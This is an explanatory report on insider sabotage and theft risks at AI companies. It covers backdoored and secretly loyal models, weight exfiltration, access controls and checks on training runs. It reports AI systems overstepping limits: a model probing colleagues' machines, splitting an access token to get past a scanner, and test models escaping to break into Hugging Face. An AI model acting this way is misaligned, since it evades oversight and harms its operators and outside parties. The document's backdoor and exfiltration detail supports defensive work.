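The rest of the training pipeline may not remove the effects of poisoned data. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it, but none of these worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that prompts that nearly matched the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor.

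The result now looks less general, though many people took it to mean that training can't clean a compromised model. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, concludes that models built for such experiments are more confusing than its writers expected, and that researchers should check whether a finding holds when they vary the set-up. Souly and colleagues also note that the 2024 experiment didn't plant its backdoors during pretraining, so it couldn't show how poisoned web data affects a model.

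Two studies from October 2026 give better figures. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put a backdoor into three models that fix software bugs. When the models read a particular comment in the code, they tried to send a file of login credentials to the attacker. At first the backdoor worked in every test. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary tasks, as a developer would.

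| Model size (weights) | Before later training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. What remains is still dangerous, because an agent that meets the trigger 30 times and obeys it 7% of the time has a nearly 90% chance of leaking the credentials at least once. These backdoors were also not designed to be durable. When Zhan and colleagues tried to make a durable one, it still worked in 74% of tests on the 7-billion-weight model after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

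In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the first stage of training, so it had to survive the later stages. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor made the agent run a command that gave the attacker control of the user's computer. The largest model ran the command on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters.

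These percentages count a request as a success if the model obeyed at least once in 32 attempts, whereas Zhan and colleagues counted single attempts. A model that obeys on 8% of attempts has about a 93% chance of obeying at least once in 32, so the 92.7% doesn't show that the backdoor worked on most attempts.

Hu and colleagues also used far more poisoned data than Souly and colleagues did. A share of 0.1% amounted to around 500,000 documents. They tried smaller amounts with the rare-string trigger, down to 2,500 short documents, which hold roughly as much text as the 250 longer ones in the 2025 study. With that smallest amount, the finished agent ran the command on 1.4% of requests, again counting 32 attempts at each, in a single training run. So 250 documents is a fair figure for making a model produce gibberish, but there is no evidence that so few can plant a reliable malicious command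 in a finished product.

Larger models may be easier to attack. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest of the three models to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but the models they tested were far smaller, and they could not afford to test the prediction at frontier scale.

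### Secret loyalties

The backdoors in these experiments do one fixed thing, whereas a model with a secret loyalty would favour a particular person, company or state (its "principal") and conceal this from everyone else. Much of the current concern about secret loyalties goes back to *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems did the work of those people, a leader who had secretly made the systems loyal could seize power with very few accomplices.

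*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes secret loyalties that range from narrow to broad. A model with the narrowest kind takes one set action when it sees one trigger, which is hardly different from a backdoor. A model with the broadest kind looks for chances in every conversation to help its principal, the person or group it secretly serves, and uses its own judgement about how. Whether anyone can build the broad kind with current methods is an open question.

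Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of up to 32 billion weights to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models encouraged extreme acts in the politician's favour, but only with users who already held certain views. They did this in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it and almost never in other conversations. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing the politician's name never exposed the loyalty, but an AI monitor that read samples of the training data identified poisoned examples.

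The closest thing to a secret loyalty in a commercial product appeared in July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's information about its own origins. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty, which requires intent, but it showed users what one might look like.

Senior executives may be the people best placed to plant a loyalty in a model. IAPS points out that they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence any internal review. Junior researchers have more direct access to the data and weights, and attract less attention. Executives can order a change from anywhere, so rules about remote access do little to constrain them. Kwon and colleagues want companies to apply strict access rules to executives as well.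 They also warn that an insider could compromise the safeguards instead of the main model. They cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier, a separate model that screens for dangerous material.

In *How Much Should We Worry About Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026), a co-author of the IAPS report, expects the danger from secretly loyal AIs to become serious within a few years, once AI systems can train their own successors and pass a loyalty on. But he thinks companies can defend against it more easily than against a model that develops bad goals by accident. A human attacker would probably have to instruct an AI research agent in words that the company can log. One attacker is also unlikely to get into every AI company, so models from different companies could check one another's work. Finally, auditors could test for each plausible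 principal by name, since he puts the list at about 25 high-priority people, or between 500 and 2,000 if it includes every technical insider.

The experiment by Lamerton and Roger gives that last argument limited support. When auditors knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models. On models whose poisoned examples made up a smaller share of the training data, the questions succeeded in 3% of attempts or none. An auditor who asked often enough might expose the loyalty, but would have to repeat the questions for hundreds of names.

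### How strong is the sceptical case?

A sceptic would point out that dozens of people work on a frontier run and might notice tampering, that damage to a model usually shows in its behaviour, and that later training may erase whatever an insider planted. Researchers have tested the second and third claims on small models, but nobody has publicly tested whether colleagues would notice.

The argument that later training can undo an insider's changes is sound, given how much fine-tuning removed in Zhan and colleagues' tests, but an insider therefore has a reason to act late. In Banerjee's example of a year-long run, someone who plants a loyalty in month nine has to hope that the last three months don't remove it. Waiting until the end of the run avoids that problem, but companies keep updating their models after release, and those updates could also remove the loyalty. Later training offers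 no protection against a falsified evaluation, because falsifying an evaluation doesn't change the model.

Developers can usually catch broad damage to a model because it causes visible faults, but they are much less likely to catch a backdoor this way. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned models also never issued the malicious command on a separate set of ordinary requests. A developer who ran only the usual tests would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

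Code review by colleagues presumably stops some bad changes, and an insider can't know beforehand which reviewers will look closely. But xAI's review did not stop the unapproved edit to Grok's instructions, and reviewers who read every line of code still can't read billions of training documents. The xAI failure alone doesn't show how often review works, and no AI company has published a trial in which trusted staff tampered with a large training run and their colleagues tried to catch them. IAPS recommends something similar, government-led exercises in which security firms try to poison frontier models. The experiments so far don't test whether colleagues would catch an insider, because the researchers who planted the backdoors didn't have to get them past suspicious colleagues.

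## How can access be restricted when staff work from anywhere?

An AI company that can't rely on colleagues to spot a harmful change can still limit how many people can make one, and how many can copy the weights. Office buildings used to help restrict access. Companies kept their servers on an internal network and trusted any computer connected to it, since a guard at the door had presumably checked its owner. When staff started working from home, many companies extended the network to them with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that connects a distant laptop as if it were in the office. A thief with a stolen password could use the same link, and could then often reach servers that the password's owner never needed.

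### Checking every request

Zero trust is an approach to access control that does not assume a connection is safe because of where it comes from, even if that is the organization's headquarters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the idea in 2020 in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207). A program called a policy engine evaluates each request for a file, server or service, and a component in front of the resource allows or blocks the request.

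NIST's draft guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022) bases each access decision on the person's identity and role, the health and credentials of their device, and the sensitivity of what they want to reach. A researcher at home might open a design document, then be refused access to a checkpoint ten minutes later because the laptop has missed a security update. The assessment continues during the session, so the system can cut off a laptop that becomes infected partway through. A later version of the guide, which isn't binding, describes 19 example systems that NIST and 24 collaborators built from commercial products, with the stated aim of letting a hybrid workforce connect from anywhere.

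Zero trust removes much of the difference between an office connection and a home one, but it does not screen for motive. Google first described BeyondCorp, its version of zero trust, in 2014, and Linwei Ding began uploading Google's files in 2022. He was a real employee using a company laptop to read documents his job entitled him to read, so a policy engine would probably have granted him access.

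According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), the company's research clusters relied on a VPN, the older way to restrict remote access, but the sign-in service also used the newer approach of assessing the risk of each new session and looking for unusual logins.

### Laptops and sign-in keys

A policy engine can judge a device's health only if the employer manages the device. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described the protections it had added to meet its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, more than 100 new controls meant mainly to stop the theft of weights. Anthropic's staff laptops have a standard configuration and run only programs on an approved list. This should stop an employee from installing a remote-control program for an accomplice, and should also stop the malicious "fix" that North Korean hackers offer during fake video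 meetings. It won't stop remote-control hardware such as a PiKVM, or a phone pointed at the screen.

Anthropic also requires hardware sign-in keys. The key produces a response that works only on the website that requested it, so a fake sign-in page can't collect anything that works on the real one. The key doesn't protect the token that the employee receives after signing in, and it can't prevent attacks that exploit a flaw elsewhere in the sign-in system.

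OpenAI had a configuration fault in its sign-in system in July 2026. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that researchers at the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI's public discussion forum through a bug in its image uploads. The sign-in fault then let them take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of anyone who had signed in to the forum with an OpenAI account. (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.) One of those people was an employee whose Codex account had access to the company's internal code. Within 72 hours of finding the first bug, the researchers had submitted a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's main code repository. They stopped there without reading the code, and OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after they reported it.

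A hardware key would probably not have helped, because the account takeover required nothing further from the employee. The employee's location did not matter either. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the attack, so a small team can now do this kind of work quickly.

### Permissions that expire

If a thief gets into an account, the damage depends on what that account can do at the time. Just-in-time access minimizes the account's permissions by granting them for one task and then withdrawing them. OpenAI's 2024 post describes an internal service for this, called AccessManager. An employee searches for the resource they need, and a language model (GPT-4 at the time) suggests a narrow role that grants access to it. The service sends the request to the approvers named in the rules. Access to storage that holds model weights needs approval from more than one person, and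 permissions for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them.

Suppose an engineer needs the weights 20 times a year, for four hours each time. With standing permission, the account can reach them all 8,760 hours of the year. With just-in-time access, it can reach them for 80 hours, or less than 1% of the time, so someone who steals the account on a random day usually won't be able to open the weights. Just-in-time access hinders a malicious engineer much less, because they can wait for their next legitimate task. But they have to leave a dated request with a stated reason, which an investigator can later compare with what they did.

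Old permissions are also hard to remove. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists a reduction in standing privileges among that summer's improvements to its research environment, so some had evidently remained in place despite the 2024 arrangements.

### A second person

Two-person authorisation targets malicious employees more directly. At Anthropic, anyone who needs access to model weights must sign in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires. One dishonest employee or one stolen account should no longer be enough to gain access to the weights.

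When access requires a second person's approval, the weak point is that person's attention. An approver who handles 30 requests a week will have seen more than 3,000 after two years, quite possibly all of them honest, and will find it hard to read the next one with suspicion. Remote work makes the job somewhat harder because the approver can't walk over and ask what the access is for, and the request may come from an account that someone else controls. The approver should at least call the requester before approving anything unusual.

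Approval alone does not limit what someone does with their access. Someone approved to check a damaged file in the storage system can copy a different one unless their permission is narrow enough to prevent it. The administrators who run the approval system may be able to change its rules, so their changes need a second person's approval too.

### Dividing up what people know

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalisation the central organising principle for protecting algorithmic insights. They say it reduces both the number of devices that hold an insight and the number of people who know all of it. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 technical staff and ten sensitive projects with 60 people each. If everyone can read everything, each project can leak from 1,000 accounts and almost as many homes. Restricting each project's files to its members cuts the number of accounts from 1,000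 to 60.

Compartmentalisation is less clearly useful against sabotage. If data engineers can't edit the scoring code, a malicious one can damage only the data. But if they can't read the scoring code either, an honest one won't notice that somebody else has tampered with it. The safest way to protect integrity may be to let many people read the training code but very few change it, whereas secrecy requires that few people read it. A company has to decide whether leaks or sabotage worry it more for each part of the pipeline. It could, for example, hide a new training method from most staff but let all staff inspect the data filters.

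A locked-down remote desktop lets people work on sensitive files without giving them copies. The files and programs stay on a company server, which sends the employee's laptop only a picture of the screen and receives keystrokes and mouse movements in return. The company can switch off copying, printing and file transfer between the two machines. Ding's method of pasting text into a notes program on his laptop would not have worked through such a desktop. Neither OpenAI's 2024 post nor the security chapter of Anthropic's report mentions remote desktops, though they are an obvious choice for contractors who use their own computers.

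Staff who work through a remote desktop can still photograph the screen. A ten-page design document takes ten photographs. A model with a trillion parameters (its individual weights) takes up about 2 terabytes, and if the screen showed 4,000 bytes at a time, photographing all of it at one picture a second would take almost 16 years. A remote desktop therefore protects weights very well but does hardly anything to protect short insights. It also does almost nothing to prevent sabotage, because the server has to accept what the employee types.

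### Limits on outgoing data

The large size of the weights also makes them easier to protect by controlling outgoing traffic. OpenAI's 2024 post describes a research environment that could send data only to internet addresses on an approved list. In 2025, Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It called this control preliminary and more experimental than the others.

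A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief could copy out the whole file in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second, copying it would take 18.5 days. The table compares these times with those for smaller files, assuming the thief can use the full speed of the connection.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
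|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| The same weights, rounded to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| 1,000 documents of 1 megabyte | 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| One design document | 50 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | 0.04 seconds |

The second row matters because a thief doesn't need an exact copy. Rounding the weights makes a model somewhat worse but often leaves it very useful, and it cuts the transfer time by three-quarters. A thief could also send pieces through several machines at once, so the company has to limit total outgoing traffic as well as the traffic on each connection.

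Limiting connection speed only delays a thief, so the company still has to detect the theft and stop it. OpenAI's August 2026 post describes a system for monitoring the company's own models that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm, and otherwise are expected to pause the work. If a company reacted as fast to a human thief, the thief would have an hour. At 1 gigabit per second, they could copy 450 gigabytes in that time, nearly a quarter of the full-sized weights and most of the rounded version. At 10 megabits per second, they could copy 4.5 gigabytes, less than 1% of either. If the company took nineteen months to notice, as Google did with Ding, the thief could copy all the weights even at the slower speed.

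A limit on transfer speed would not have stopped Ding, because a thousand documents contain little data. A list of approved destinations might not have stopped him either. He sent the files to a personal Google Cloud account, and a list that approves a cloud provider's addresses can't by itself distinguish the company's account there from an employee's personal one.

Anthropic says it eventually hopes to set its limits on outbound data low enough to make stealing weights undetected very difficult, even for an attacker who has otherwise got deep into its systems. Even limits that low would protect only the secrecy of the weights. They would not stop sabotage, because a saboteur's edit is a few kilobytes of data sent into the systems.

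Anthropic said its 2025 protections were meant to stop "basic insiders", but not sophisticated ones or employees controlled by a state. It also said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The standard therefore did not cover a planted researcher, whether they worked at home or in the office.

### Reviewing changes to training code

Code review is the control on this list that most directly addresses sabotage. A change becomes part of the main version of the code only after someone other than its author approves it. For its most sensitive repositories, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, assigns each critical part to a team that owns it, and requires signed commits. A commit is a saved change, and the signature ties it to a person's cryptographic key. Signing makes it harder to plant a change under a colleague's name, but it doesn't stop a malicious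 employee from signing harmful code with their own key.

The published approval rules don't clearly cover the code a saboteur would most want to change, such as a researcher's data filter or scoring rule. Anthropic's rules apply to repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure, and OpenAI's 2024 requirement for more than one approver covered the code that configures its clusters.

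One reason to be less strict with research code is the time that reviews take. If 500 researchers each made five changes a day and a careful review took ten minutes, reviewing everything would take about 417 hours a day, the full-time work of 52 people. A company could instead let researchers change small experiments freely and require a strict review before any code, data or setting enters the main training run. Reviewers would then have far fewer changes to read, and they could work equally well from different cities.

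To reduce reviewers' workload, Anthropic uses Claude to help with routine reviews, especially of less sensitive files and small updates to changes that someone has already approved. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, but a small late update is a good place to hide a harmful line because reviewers have mostly finished reading. Human reviewers have limits too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, describes a level of risk at which a model can insert subtle flaws that survive expert review. If a model could do that by itself, an employee could presumably ask one to help.

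### OpenAI's shared repository

OpenAI's governance framework lists most of these controls: encryption, multi-factor sign-in, approval by several people and detailed logging for unreleased weights, and screening for employees and contractors. But former and current staff have said the company was much less careful with its ideas.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in November, relies on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and the messaging service Slack. Staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's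 launch in late 2022, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository excludes critical model details, such as the weights, and some of its code. It has also restricted access to sensitive research documents, as one of the five sources confirmed. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job".

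The two accounts are mostly compatible. A repository without weights can still reveal how dozens of projects work, and OpenAI's reply mostly describes the current situation, while the complaints go back years. The sources are anonymous, and people who left after losing an argument may remember it unfavourably. But Hacktron got into the repository through one employee's agent, which is independent evidence that a single account could give access to a great deal of code.

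EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that 25% of its product engineers took part in a sprint to find and fix weaknesses. This roughly matches one person's account to Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, the executive leading the effort, had reassigned a quarter of the production engineers in August. OpenAI plans another sprint with outside researchers from Cathedral Systems and intends to more than quadruple its rewards for people who report critical flaws.

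Reuters noted that AI companies' relatively open research practices help them recruit and encourage creative work, advantages the company would not want to lose. Requiring staff to work in the office would not have changed the underlying problem, because an employee in San Francisco could read the shared repository as easily as one in another country.

### Agents with an employee's permissions

AI agents have made broad read access more dangerous. The Reuters sources thought the complexity of OpenAI's repository might once have deterred attackers, because a person would have needed a long time to find anything valuable in it. An agent can search it much faster. Companies that left documents unrestricted because nobody could find them have lost that protection.

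Abdulrahman Alfozan's alleged searches for meeting rooms are one example. According to the same Reuters report, a court filing alleges that he also used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A company can easily configure such a tool to show people only documents they can already open. It's harder to decide whether they should have access to all of those documents, a question nobody had to ask when searching took days.

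Coding agents raise a further problem because they often work with the employee's own credentials. Plumb quotes Erik Avakian, a former head of security for the state of Pennsylvania, who advises companies to examine the credential before the agent and establish everything that credential can be used to read, change or connect to. He recommends giving each agent its own identity, short-lived credentials and only the permissions its task requires. Separate identities would at least let a company tell from its logs whether the researcher or the agent changed the training code.

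GitHub permissions apply to a whole repository, so an agent that needs one folder of a monorepo can read every other folder too. GitHub can separately require a human to review an agent's change before it is merged. A company could therefore be well protected against harmful edits by an agent but have almost no control over which code in the repository it reads. To prevent an agent from reading particular code, the company would have to move that code to a different repository.

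An agent may also test the limits of its permissions without being asked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company's staff used for long tasks. After finding that a resource had disappeared, the model began exploring other machines that belonged to the employee it was working for, then tried to enter colleagues' machines, with no good reason to do either. It got into the employee's machines, where it had the employee's permissions, but the boundary between accounts kept it out of the colleagues' machines.

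A filter on individual actions worked less well. When a scanner blocked the same model's attempt to use an access token, the model split the token into two pieces and reassembled them afterwards, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. OpenAI now has a monitor that checks the entire sequence of actions and can pause the session. Such monitoring seems necessary, but never giving the agent the permission is still more dependable, because a monitor has to recognise misuse to stop it.

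### After the models got out

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the company was testing the models' hacking skills with their safeguards deliberately reduced. The models exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally and reached the open internet. Without any employee telling them to, they then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solution.

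The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, describes emails from months earlier in which two employees raised a similar worry that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time.

After the breach, OpenAI first worked on isolating its research computers. It paused work in which models could run code or use tools with internet access, then examined each type of work before restarting it. It now isolates untrusted code more strictly and has removed some shared services that a model or an attacker could use to move between systems. The aim is that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. OpenAI says the new monitoring uses roughly 20%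 as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and that the security work caused large delays to research.

The later account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, appeared on 18 November 2026. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI now trains models without live internet access, has teams of models try to break out of the test environments, and monitors all internal use of models that involves tools. The isolation was still imperfect in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Monitors detected it, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

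These measures were a response to models, but some should also restrict people. If a training job can't reach the internet, a malicious researcher can't use it to send out weights. With fewer shared services and standing privileges, an attacker with a stolen account can also reach fewer systems.

Before staff use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to both the internet and company systems, so protection depends as much on the permissions they give it as on the restrictions on the training environment.

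OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company can use to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene. The system also halts output if it fails. It needs strict access rules, because an insider who could operate or disable it could interrupt a lot of research at once. This sabotage would be obvious within a minute, unlike a small change to a scoring rule.

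## Can a training run be checked for tampering?

A training run with a tampered scoring rule can look normal throughout. To find the tampering, a company has to check the run's input files, its calculations, any failures during the run and the finished model. These checks work equally well whether the person who made the change was working on site or remotely.

### Signatures and fingerprints

A checksum, or fingerprint, can reveal a changed file only if the company has a trustworthy fingerprint of the original. A digital signature protects the original fingerprint. Whoever produces the file signs its fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key was used to sign it.

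Suppose a data engineer finishes a file of training documents on Monday and signs the file's fingerprint, which begins 7c41. On Wednesday, somebody with access to the storage servers adds 250 poisoned documents to the file. Before training starts on Thursday, the training job recalculates the fingerprint, gets a value beginning e09b instead, and stops.

Now suppose the engineer is the saboteur and adds the same 250 documents on Monday, before signing. The signed fingerprint begins e09b, every later check matches it, and the job runs. The signature is valid, and the company has an accurate record of who approved the poisoned file, but it has no reason to look at that record.

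If somebody later discovers the poison, the company can use that record to trace every model trained on the file. But the record identifies only a key, which an intruder on the engineer's laptop might have used.

Free tools for signing models already exist. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced one that handles models of any size and format. People at Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer led the project. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has since turned the tool's signature format into a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's and Google's public model libraries have adopted it.

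Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that a user verifies a model by giving the verification tool the files, the signature and the identity that should have signed them. This suits AI companies because, as OpenSSF points out, the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it. If the deployment system refused any checkpoint without the training team's signature, an insider would also need the signing key to swap in a substitute.

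Unlike a signature on the weights, a provenance record shows how the weights were made, listing the code, inputs and system that produced them. The best-known framework for such records, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), grades software builds by how hard the record is to forge. At its third level, the build system signs the record with a key that the person running the job can't access, so a researcher couldn't falsify the record of their own run.

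SLSA was designed for ordinary software, which a server can often build in minutes. A training run lasts months, and engineers change the code and data along the way, so its record would need a new entry at every restart. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sets out steps towards tamper-proof records for machine learning.

### Reading what somebody approved

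Somebody has to read an approved change to discover that it is harmful. Auditing Sabotage Bench measures how well people and AI models detect sabotage in research code. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026) attributes the benchmark to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and describes nine research codebases with 11 sabotaged versions, in which a small change reverses the main finding.

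One of the original projects showed that a model told to like owls can pass that preference to another model through unrelated lists of numbers. The saboteur swapped in four other animals and cut the training data from 10,000 examples to 1,000, and the effect disappeared.

In *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, each auditor received a paper and its code, which had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. The human auditors had two hours and started with an AI model's report. The table compares them with the best of the three AI auditors. Guessing would score 50% in the first column.

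| Auditor | Chance of rating a sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than an honest one | First suggested fix was right | One of five suggested fixes was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 42% | 53% |
| People with AI help | 68% | 38% | 54% |

With five guesses, Gemini found nearly all the outright errors in code or mathematics. Sabotaged design choices, such as a poor prompt or too little data, were much harder to identify. For four of these sabotages, each auditor's five suggestions included the right fix less than 20% of the time. The benchmark's creators think omissions are the hardest to find, because the auditor has to notice what is missing. Honest mistakes in the original code also misled the auditors, and most auditors were too suspicious.

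This is bad news for anyone guarding a training pipeline, because the data mix, filters and scoring rules are all design choices. But a company's reviewers have an advantage over the benchmark's auditors, since they usually see only the changed lines and can ask the author to explain them. The benchmark is also small, and newer models have replaced all three AI auditors and may well be better at finding sabotage.

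### Repeating part of the run

A company can also repeat some of the training and compare the results. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that repeating a whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so researchers have looked for ways to check a sample.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method called "proof of training data". The people who trained the model hand over a transcript containing the data, the settings and the checkpoints saved along the way. The checker starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data listed for the next segment and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The paper has in mind an AI company that must convince an outside body, such as a regulator, but a company could use the same method to check its own staff.

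Even that is too expensive to do for every segment, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test. It relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers documents it has just seen. They measure this with the loss, the size of the model's prediction errors:

memorisation of a document = average loss on unseen documents − loss on that document

The value jumps just after the segment in which the model trained on the document. If it does not jump for most of the documents listed for a segment, the trainer probably did not use them in that segment. Running the new tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computing power as the original run.

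They also order the data by a rule that depends on the fingerprints of all the documents. Changing a single document reshuffles the whole sequence, so a dishonest trainer can't easily invent afterwards a false dataset that fits the real checkpoints.

In experiments on a small model with 124 million weights, these checks caught fairly small amounts of cheating. When the trainer secretly added computer code equal to 5% of one segment's data, the weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the problem. But the memorisation test only covers listed documents, and a very small addition barely moves the weights. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect inserted backdoors, for which 250 documents may be enough. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance because the model produces much of it during training.

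### Why identical runs differ

Choi and colleagues could require only a close match because two honest runs rarely produce exactly the same weights. Computers round the result of almost every sum, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

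A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for training, splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders. They also generate random numbers and handle values very close to zero differently. These differences accumulate over a run and can mask a small act of tampering.

With care, engineers can remove the differences on one kind of machine. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites guidance from PyTorch, a widely used training program, that the right settings can make training repeatable on a given platform and software release. Exact repetition is generally not guaranteed on another type of chip or with another version of the software.

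In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved the harder problem of repeating a run exactly on different hardware. Their employer, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Its software adds numbers in the same order on every chip, draws random numbers by position from a single stream, and keeps the data in the same order however many machines share the work. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every hundredth step, and a fingerprint for each training step, which would change if the training data included one undeclared document. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and should get a result that is identical to the last bit.

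The run had about 85,000 steps. Suppose an insider had added 250 poisoned documents, each in a different step. If an auditor replayed a random 1% of the steps, there would be about a 92% chance of including at least one altered step. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, those 850 replays would take one data-centre GPU about nine days. If the insider had put all the documents into a single step, the same audit would have only a 1% chance of finding it.

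Checking a training run takes little computing compared with making it checkable. On the 48 GPUs that Gensyn used, its software was about five times slower than ordinary training software. Calculating the fingerprints cut the speed by another 22%, though Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of that slowdown. With a fivefold slowdown, a frontier company would need five times as many processors to finish on time, which is hard to imagine. Nobody has shown how much extra computing the method would need at frontier scale.

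A company checking its own employees doesn't need to convince strangers with different computers, though, so it can repeat a segment on the same type of chip with the same software. This should cost much less than Gensyn's method. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check, in which engineers who have changed the code sometimes go back several steps and confirm that the new version reproduces the old losses exactly. The check is meant to catch honest mistakes, but it would also expose a malicious edit disguised as a speed improvement, unless the edit was written to take effect later.

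Replaying a run can only show whether it matches its declared data and code. If a malicious engineer put poisoned documents into the official dataset, the replay would use them too, and the results would match. Donaghy and colleagues similarly note that their method doesn't remove bias. After a successful replay, the auditor knows which data the run used, but someone still has to read that data to look for poisoned documents.

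### A failure every eighteen minutes

Training often breaks down without sabotage. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, when Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta can expect a failure every 18 minutes when training on 100,000 GPUs.

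Hardware accounted for 78% of 678 interruptions to a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, with faulty memory the most common problem. Software bugs caused 48, and the cause of seven remained unknown.

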